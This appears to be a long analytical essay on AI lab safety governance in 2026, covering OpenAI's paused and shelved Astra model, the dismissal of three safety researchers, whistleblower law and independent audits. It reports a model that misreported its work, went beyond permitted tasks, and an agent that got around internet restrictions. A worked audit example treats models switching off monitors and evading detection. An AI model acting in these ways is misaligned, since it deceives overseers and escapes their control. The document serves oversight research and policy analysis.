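The main drawback is that nobody below Jain has the job of considering all the risks together. Some dangers come from a combination of abilities, such as the hacking skill and long-range autonomy at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the specialist in each ability might reasonably call it manageable. The new structure can also blur responsibility. TNW observes that regulators and reporters could point to the old team after a bad decision, and reports that OpenAI had not said who now decides in each field. The company's later statement listed the fields but named only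 Jain.

On the present evidence, the break-up was not itself an override, because nobody has shown that leadership removed the team in order to do something the team had advised against. The team never had a veto, and the Safety Advisory Group kept its formal role. The reorganisation matters more for later decisions, because the public will find it harder to learn whether anyone objected to them. Dismissing individual safety researchers, which OpenAI also did, can have a similar effect.

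### The pauses of 2026 and the shelved model

Leadership at both OpenAI and Anthropic has also repeatedly held work back. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

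Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would not be able to proceed until the runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In late September, OpenAI paused training again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

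Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also had no plan to release the more powerful internal model that Axios had reported on.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Jain said that the model ["didn't quite meet the bar"]. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its developer conference, and *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that some users quickly promised to switch to Anthropic.

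These cases are good evidence against the view that executives always put the launch first. It is less clear whether they are evidence of a working check, because an executive who is free to proceed can also choose to stop. In one hypothetical company, safety staff can block a release, and the company stops in 95% of the cases where they object. In another, leadership can overrule them freely. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be either type, then sees it stop a release after safety staff object. If the second type would also stop 80% of the time, because a recent scandal has made stopping prudent, the observer should raise the probability that the check is real from 50% to only 54%. If the second type would stop just 20% of the time, because nobody is watching and delay is expensive, the probability rises to 83%.

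The August pauses are closer to the first case. They followed a break-in that had brought OpenAI worldwide attention, and almost any leadership would have slowed down. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative, because OpenAI made it at a commercial cost and based it on its own tests, which outsiders hadn't seen. But the company was under heavy scrutiny in September, and it didn't lose its whole investment, since it plans to build later versions on the same base model. Sceptics suspected a publicity stunt to make the technology look powerful. Jackson thinks this is unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

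None of the public accounts describes a disagreement in September between OpenAI's safety staff and its executives, who may well have agreed from the start. To know whether the safety staff can restrain the leadership, one would need a case where the staff opposed releasing a model, the executives wanted to release it, and it stayed unreleased. Counting announced pauses doesn't help much, because a company has far more reason to publicise its restraint than a safety recommendation it rejected.

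The Astra case also shows how much leadership can decide by setting the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level. By August 2026 it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it was still preparing the new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

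OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements, rather than applying the framework's halt on developing Critical models. This was not necessarily a breach, since OpenAI had not yet designated the model as Critical in August and was strengthening its safeguards in the meantime. But OpenAI decided when to make the designation and which safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI has since turned some of this restraint into procedure. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, a model must now pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. If the reviewers can refuse, this is an improvement over ad hoc pauses. The post also says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework is stricter because it tasks the group with reviewing every deployment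 within its scope. The new wording may just be loose, but it leaves room for the second form of override.

Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving the model but still finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. A competitor with the same test results could have launched. One reader replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. Any company can hold back its model without permission, but it doesn't follow that the company alone should be able to decide to release it.

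### The case for giving executives the last word

Someone has to weigh the risk of a release against its benefits and the drawbacks of delay, and safety staff usually have only part of the information needed. Jain, who runs safety at OpenAI, described safety and alignment as involving "a trade-off". It can also help to have one identifiable person make the decision, because a committee that can veto a launch but doesn't have to answer for the consequences of delay may refuse too easily.

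Safety staff can also be wrong. The GPT-4o testers who sensed a problem were right, and people remember the case for that reason. Nobody keeps a public list of updates that felt slightly off to a tester and then caused no trouble. If such updates are common, letting any uneasy tester stop a launch would block many harmless improvements.

How often a veto may be wrong and still be worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, D the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and p the chance that the model is dangerous when the staff object. Blocking is the better choice on average if pH is greater than (1 − p)D, which means that p must exceed

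D / (H + D).

For a veto to be worthwhile, safety staff need to be right more than half the time if a bad release does as much harm as a needless delay, but only about 2% of the time if it does 50 times as much. An irritating chatbot is closer to the first case, and a model that helps with biological weapons is far beyond the second. The calculation leaves out some harms, such as attacks that a delayed model would have helped to prevent, and executives could fairly dispute how much more harm a bad release does than a delay. But the fact that a safety veto would sometimes be mistaken is, on its own, a weak argument against having one for catastrophic risks.

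The need for balance is a better argument for letting executives overrule advice than for the other forms of override. A chief executive who reads a recommendation, weighs it against the benefits and rejects it in writing has done that balancing. Executives have less information to weigh if they skip the review, set a date that leaves no time for it, or have a safety team too depleted to produce a recommendation.

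Executives can fairly reply that they need to set dates, revise rules and reorganise staff without proving their good faith each time. A company that had to justify every reorganisation to the public would soon stop working. Leadership could still address most of the concern with little disruption by postponing a launch when testers ask for more time, and by disclosing after each major release whether it followed the safety group's recommendation. This disclosure would reveal no trade secrets and nothing useful to an attacker, and it would give the safety group's members reason to expect that a written objection might one day become public.

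## What happens when safety staff object

Safety staff who lose an argument with leadership still know things that outsiders don't, such as which test went wrong, where the company keeps the logs, and what a risk report contained before someone shortened it. An employee can tell an evaluator about an important document that the evaluator could miss even after reading thousands of others. The public might never have learned that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week if nobody had been willing to talk.

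Outside oversight can therefore fail even if the company gives the evaluator everything it asks for, because employees are afraid to speak. How much they risk depends largely on whom they tell.

### Four ways to raise a concern

- Internal dissent: an employee argues with colleagues, managers or directors inside the company.
- Authorised contact with an evaluator: the company allows an employee to share certain information with an outsider, who has usually promised to keep it confidential.
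- Whistleblowing to an authority: an employee reports a danger or a breach of the law to a regulator, the police or a legislature, with or without the company's permission.
- Leaking: an employee gives confidential information to someone, such as a reporter, when neither the company nor a whistleblower law allows it.

An employee who says that a new model hides more of its reasoning could be doing any of these, depending on whom they tell. People can leak to prevent a disaster or go to a regulator out of spite, so motive doesn't determine which it is. Employees can also easily cross these boundaries by accident. Someone with permission to discuss a proposal with an outside researcher might reveal a technical detail that the permission doesn't cover.

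Employees can also criticise their employer publicly without revealing anything confidential. In a post that thezvi quotes, Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring models' chains of thought, and Wang was a co-author.

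The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of what led to the dismissals, and the article also ran in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel. He also helped write a similar proposal inside the company and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

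On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff questioned several employees. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

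The researchers describe three different explanations. Korbak, the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that she told the executive immediately when she opened a sensitive email by mistake.

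All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni thinks all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press (2026).

OpenAI rejected this in a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full. It attributed the dismissals to violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," OpenAI wrote. It also told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the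 company's commitment to safety*.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or whether any of it reached someone who shouldn't have had it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal wasn't an approved channel but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong in OpenAI's view. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source.

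The timing is consistent with retaliation, because all three had recently been outspoken about safety, but also with an honest leak investigation, which would start with the employees who had the most contact with outside researchers. The disappearing messages are inconclusive too, because they may have contained evidence against the researchers or evidence that would have cleared them. Korbak says setting messages to disappear is a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. It would help to know whether OpenAI kept other employees who had handled information in the same way but had never criticised the company.

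Earlier disputes have made outsiders more suspicious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. These disputes are a reason to examine the next dismissal more closely, but they can't establish OpenAI's motive in any of them.

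### The chilling-effect argument

After their dismissal, the three researchers sent an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its own safety researchers and others. They also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The argument behind this warning runs roughly as follows:

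1. Outside evaluators need information that only employees can give them.
2. Employees weigh the good that speaking might do against the chance of losing their jobs.
3. They estimate that chance partly from what happens to colleagues.
4. They cannot tell what these three colleagues did wrong.
5. So they avoid even contact that the company would permit, and evaluators learn less.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. The fourth depends on what OpenAI told its staff privately. Wang says employees were hearing "vague rumors", while OpenAI says its policies were always clear. As for the conclusion, Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but they might confide in him. Before the dismissals, staff at the top AI companies had been fairly outspoken, and more than 1,000 signed a letter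 in July calling for slower development. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's staff before and after October would be much better evidence than either side's impressions.

Balesni and Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI gave METR a new assignment in November. The new assignment doesn't show that employees will speak freely to METR's staff.

Even a modest reluctance to speak up could matter a lot when few people know about a problem. Suppose each employee who knows about a flaw has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, independently of the others. The evaluator is almost certain to hear about it if 20 people know, and has a 51% chance if only two know. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 64% with 20 people and about 10% with two.

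### The company's need to protect secrets

The counterargument is that no company can let employees decide which secrets to share. The designs of OpenAI's models are among its most valuable assets, and leaking them could also make the world less safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's report "confused" but said he worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. A competitor that read about a powerful, opaque technique might well try to copy it. Leaks would also hurt evaluators, because companies would show them less. And if OpenAI could never dismiss researchers who had criticised it, they could keep their jobs even after real misconduct.

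These are good reasons to have strict rules and enforce them, but they don't justify unclear rules, which deter employees from conversations that endanger no secrets.

Suppose an employee would give up $10,000 to raise a concern with an evaluator, and losing her job would cost her $500,000 in pay and shares. She will speak only if she thinks the chance of being fired for it is below 2%. A clear rule permitting the conversation brings that chance close to zero. But if she thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will later call the conversation a breach and fire her, her expected loss is $25,000, which is more than she would give up, so she stays quiet.

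This can happen even if OpenAI was right to fire all three researchers. They may have done something that hardly anyone else at the company would consider doing, but colleagues who don't know what it was have to allow for the possibility that they do it too.

OpenAI may be unable to explain its reasons further, and Thezvi accepts that there could be legal, ethical and practical obstacles to doing so even if those reasons were good. But OpenAI could publish rules for future contact without discussing the three researchers, whose letter asked it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The interview restrictions in OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo set some of these rules.

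Anthropic's list of what its staff may not share with METR is easier to follow than a rule that employees must infer from a colleague's dismissal. But the list includes model architectures. An Anthropic researcher who shared Balesni's worry that a new architecture would make models harder to monitor would need approval before giving METR the details, which could keep an important concern from reaching the evaluator.

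### OpenAI's former exit terms

OpenAI used to discourage criticism more directly. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. Such an agreement can forbid even criticism that reveals no confidential information. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount.

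In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that wasn't yet illegal.

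### Whistleblower law and internal channels

California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. Employers may not use a contract or policy to prevent such reports, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

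The law's main limitation is that it covers few workers. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that it covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Contractors, outside auditors and most other staff are excluded, though other California laws may still protect them. The reported danger must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

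SB 53 also requires an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A court can quickly order an employer to stop retaliating and can award legal fees, but Luskin notes that the Act doesn't specify back pay or damages. Employers can still discipline people for unrelated misconduct.

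Companies had internal channels for raising concerns before the law required them. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets employees report suspected breaches of it under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and Anthropic's policy of the same year promised staff a way to contact the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously. Such channels work best when someone has broken a rule that leadership wants to enforce. They offer less to an employee who thinks a rule is too weak, because the company can truthfully say that nobody has broken it.

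The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the AI industry. It would protect them when they report security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, or failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. An employee who won a case could get their job back, with double back pay and compensation. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

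The bill also adopts the burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. An employee would have to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This is sensible when an employee has both raised a concern and allegedly broken a rule, because the employer usually holds most of the evidence.

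| Concern | SB 53 protects a covered employee? | Would the federal bill? |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer has broken its own published safety framework | Yes | Only if this also breaks federal law or leaves a substantial and specific danger without a proper response |
| A model could contribute to a disaster with more than 50 deaths | Yes, if the risk is foreseeable and fits the Act's definition | Yes, if the company has failed to respond appropriately |
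| A model endangers a smaller number of people | Generally no | Yes, on the same condition |
| Weak security could let someone steal an advanced model | Only if it creates a catastrophic risk or breaks the Act | Yes |
| Leadership has made a lawful decision that the employee considers unwise | No, without a danger of the required kind | No, without a danger of the required kind |

The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. Grassley had tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but that bill's future was uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Bills that haven't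 passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists reporters or private evaluators among the people an employee may safely report to. Balesni's discussions with a board member and an executive could qualify for protection under SB 53 if he was disclosing a danger of the required kind, but proposing a new industry commitment may not count as disclosing one. Korbak's conversations with METR would not qualify, however serious their subject, because METR has no public authority. An employee who wants to tell an evaluator what a risk report left out still has to rely mainly on the company's permission.

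## Independent audits of safety claims

Most investors can't inspect a company's books, so they rely on an auditor, who compares the company's private records with its public statements and signs an opinion. Illinois has passed a law that will bring something similar to frontier AI companies, and researchers have proposed more demanding versions.

An audit in this sense provides assurance, an independent opinion on whether a company's claims are true. It gives the auditor no power over the company's decisions. If the auditor finds a safety claim unsupported, the company can still release the model, though it may have to explain that decision to customers, insurers or a court.

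If a developer claims that its filters block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, an audit of that claim would test whether they do. A capability test would instead measure what the model can do with the filters off, and a compliance review would check whether the developer tested the filters as its own policy requires.

A developer can pass a compliance check by having a weak policy. If the policy requires a yearly test with 50 dangerous requests but sets no pass mark, the developer complies by running the test, even if its filters stop only 30 of the requests.

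### The design in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against outside standards. The audits they propose would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

Some proponents of independent audits want the auditor to assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one part of it can be misleading. An auditor might examine the flagship product while staff use a riskier internal model. The company might change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Two components might each be safe alone but dangerous together, or a company might protect its public service well and its stored model weights badly. Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the bioweapon filters were off for months, show how an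 audit of only the public product could miss a serious gap.

How much an auditor can say depends on how much the auditor has checked. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could say | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks. Questions to the model and a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment |
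| 2, moderate | Months. Deeper model access, decision records, incident history, staff interviews | We reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years. Full access to all models and authority to examine anything | We can see every major training run, and computing records rule out hidden ones above an agreed size | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment or hardware |
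| 4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several audit teams | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

At the first level, the auditor largely relies on what the company tells it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first audits of this kind. That fits, because METR couldn't verify the estimate of effective compute its review relied on. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

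The scale assumes that auditors get broader access as they get deeper access. Apollo's deep but narrow agreement with OpenAI doesn't fit this pattern.

Evaluation nonprofits, accounting firms, law firms, security testers and government bodies could take part in an audit. One lead auditor would take responsibility for the result and could hire specialists, for example in biosecurity. Lead auditors wouldn't be allowed to own shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else involved would have to disclose any they own. An audit firm should also avoid depending on any single client for much of its income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but an auditor with six equal clients would get almost 17% from each, so AI may need a higher limit.

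A separate body would oversee the auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. This body would be a nonprofit that sets standards, accredits auditors, inspects their work and can revoke their accreditation. Government would have final approval of its standards. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, and giving people from outside AI and auditing significant representation, so that neither the industry nor any one government controls the body.

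Many of the paper's co-authors work at organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from demand for auditing. They also know from experience what evaluators fail to see, and the paper specifies what each level would miss.

### One claim from statement to verdict

Apollo Research published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September 2026. Its assessments focus on specific claims and end in a public report. This approach resembles a safety case, a structured argument for why a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could build such a case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

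One of the claims Apollo is assessing at OpenAI is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists records of flagged behaviour and of interventions among the material Apollo will see. A hypothetical audit of the same claim at another developer could go as follows:

1. The developer states the claim: no model attempted to subvert its controls during internal use between June and September. It agrees with the auditor on which models this covers and what counts as an attempt. Switching off a monitor counts, but deleting the wrong file by mistake doesn't.
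2. The auditor works out what the claim depends on. The logs have to be complete, the monitor has to notice attempts, and staff have to judge its alerts correctly.
3. The auditor compares the logs with records of computing use. They match, and show 2 million sessions.
4. The monitor flagged 400 of these sessions, and staff dismissed all of them as harmless. The auditor rereads all 400 and concludes that two were real attempts.
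5. The auditor stages 200 attempts to see whether the monitor notices. It catches 180, or 90%.
6. The auditor reads 3,000 sessions chosen at random from those that the monitor didn't flag, and finds no attempts.
7. The developer reviews the draft for factual errors. It shows that one of the two attempts was an authorised security exercise, and the auditor removes it.

One real attempt remains, so the claim is false. The developer might well have passed a compliance check, because staff had reviewed every flagged session.

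The developer could instead make the weaker claim that attempts were rare. If the monitor catches 90% of attempts and caught one, the likely total is about 1.1, but only if real attempts resemble the staged ones. Using the random sample avoids that assumption, but the result is far less reassuring. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged sessions contained an attempt, the chance of finding none in a sample of 3,000 would still be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). At that rate, there would be roughly 2,000 unnoticed attempts across 2 million sessions.

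The auditor could therefore publish a verdict such as "The original claim is false. Attempts of the kinds we staged were probably rare. We can't say whether the models made attempts of other kinds."

Readers also need to know how the auditor reached the verdict. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 28 earlier works to identify six things an auditor should report: who the auditor is, what the audit covered, its methods, its access and resources, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. In this example, the most important details would be the size of the random sample and the design of the staged attempts.

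### Illinois, California and the White House Accord

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, these developers must each hire an outside auditor every year.

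The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the Act's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, disclose conflicts of interest and be signed by the lead auditor.

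The audit is mainly a compliance check. Like California's SB 53, the Act lets developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer with lax thresholds could get a clean report. However, the section the auditor checks also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, similar to the ban in SB 53. On a natural reading, the auditor would have to check whether the developer's claims about risk were misleading, which is much closer to auditing those claims. The Act doesn't specify how far the auditor should go.

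Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get a redacted copy, so they may see less than the auditor did. Another clause exempts unredacted reports they hold from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected them to have some.

The Act bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other but doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares and might also cover a business partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic.

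California considered two related bills in 2025, neither of which became law that year. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose whichever body granted it most easily. Injured people could also have lost their cases because of a certifier's mistake. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law, and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment makes bad auditors easier to trace, but it doesn't stop a company from hiring the most lenient auditor enrolled.

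*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. According to the accord's text, quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), the outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a weak control that works as designed would pass.

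The Accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". According to ITPro, OpenAI says its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire support its commitments under the Accord. Those four assessments cover only selected parts of OpenAI's controls, and the Accord's four layers do not specify how much of a company the outside assessment must cover.

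| | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | The developer | The company | Usually the company, under standard terms meant to stop it shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Who pays? | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | Not specified | The company at first, but someone else from level 3 |
| What does the auditor see? | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | Not specified | More at each level |
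| What does the public see? | A summary and a redacted report | The four layers don't mention publication | A standard summary of the scope, level and conclusions |
| What follows a bad finding? | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones | The board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem | The company's certification can lapse. Customers, insurers or the law may impose other consequences |

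Illinois can fine a developer for violating its own safety framework, but not simply for ignoring an auditor's recommendations. Even the higher fine is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the Act covers. The Accord's promise to fix problems is broader, but no outside authority can enforce it.

### Breaking the financial tie

Illinois prohibits audit fees that depend on the result but lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. The Gujarat experiment is some evidence for combining central payment with random assignment of auditors and checks on their work.

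A government could collect a levy from developers and use it to pay auditors centrally. Illinois already requires each large developer to pay its share of the cost of administering the Act, so a levy for audits would extend an existing practice. If six developers each needed an audit costing $1 million, the fund would need $6 million a year. Each developer would pay $1 million if the cost were split equally, but if shares depended on revenue, a company with $500 million of a combined $100 billion would pay $30,000.

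A levy achieves little if the developer still picks the auditor. A public body could instead assign auditors by lottery from an accredited list, after removing those with conflicts of interest. A lottery leaves less room for politics than letting officials choose, since a government might want to protect a national champion or punish a company it dislikes. Developers could reject an auditor for a specific security reason if the public body agreed.

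Rotating auditors regularly would make it harder for them to become too friendly with a developer's staff. But each new team would have to spend months learning how the company works, and over time every auditor would learn every developer's secrets. Replacing only the lead auditor every few years would avoid most of these problems. American law already requires the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit to step aside after five years.

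Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could check audits by having a second auditor repeat them with the same access. If the body rechecked one audit in five at random, an auditor who slanted one report a year would have a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked within five years. In the example above, the second auditor could reread the 400 flagged sessions. If the two auditors often disagreed about which were real attempts, readers would learn that the verdict depended heavily on judgement.

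Auditors would still need access under any of these reforms. A developer that doesn't choose or pay its auditor could still be slow to produce documents. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors can. They also recommend a fair process for settling any dispute.

### Are there enough auditors, and do their methods work?

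The shortage of qualified auditors is a serious constraint, but the number needed may be manageable at first. If eight developers each needed ten auditors for four months a year, the work would require the equivalent of about 27 full-time staff. A permanent team of 15 at each developer would require 120. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers and bringing in specialists from other fields. They also worry that auditors with little money could refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, and recommend some legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

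Immature audit methods are harder to fix by hiring. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Frontier Model Forum says there are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. A post from Redwood Research considers two ways to show that an alignment test would catch a misaligned model: checking whether the model is capable of fooling the test, and planting bad behaviour in similar models to see whether the test finds it. The post argues that neither kind of evidence currently gives strong support. The hypothetical audit has the same weakness, because it relied on staged attempts to estimate how many real attempts the monitor had missed.

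But auditors can already check many other claims without a new science of deception, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported, followed its release procedure or left a filter off. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replicating tests can reveal errors in the original work, and that reviewers can catch flawed arguments, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Where no reliable method exists, an auditor can decline to give an opinion, which would embarrass a company that has claimed to be confident.

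An audit could also make people feel safer than they should. An auditor might write that a developer had "substantially complied" with Illinois law, and the public might take this to mean that its models were safe. Politicians might then see less need for stricter rules. Stating the level of assurance helps, but few people will know what level 1 means. Including the main limitation in the verdict, such as "we relied on the company's own records", would help more. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, so that a company can't advertise an old result after changing its model.

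People may still misunderstand audits, but the alternative at present is mostly to rely on the company's own assurances, which are just as easy to misread. An audit seems likely to leave the public worse off only if people trust it much more than it deserves or if it replaces stronger oversight.

Cost matters most for smaller developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $20 million 5%, which might deter the smaller company from competing.

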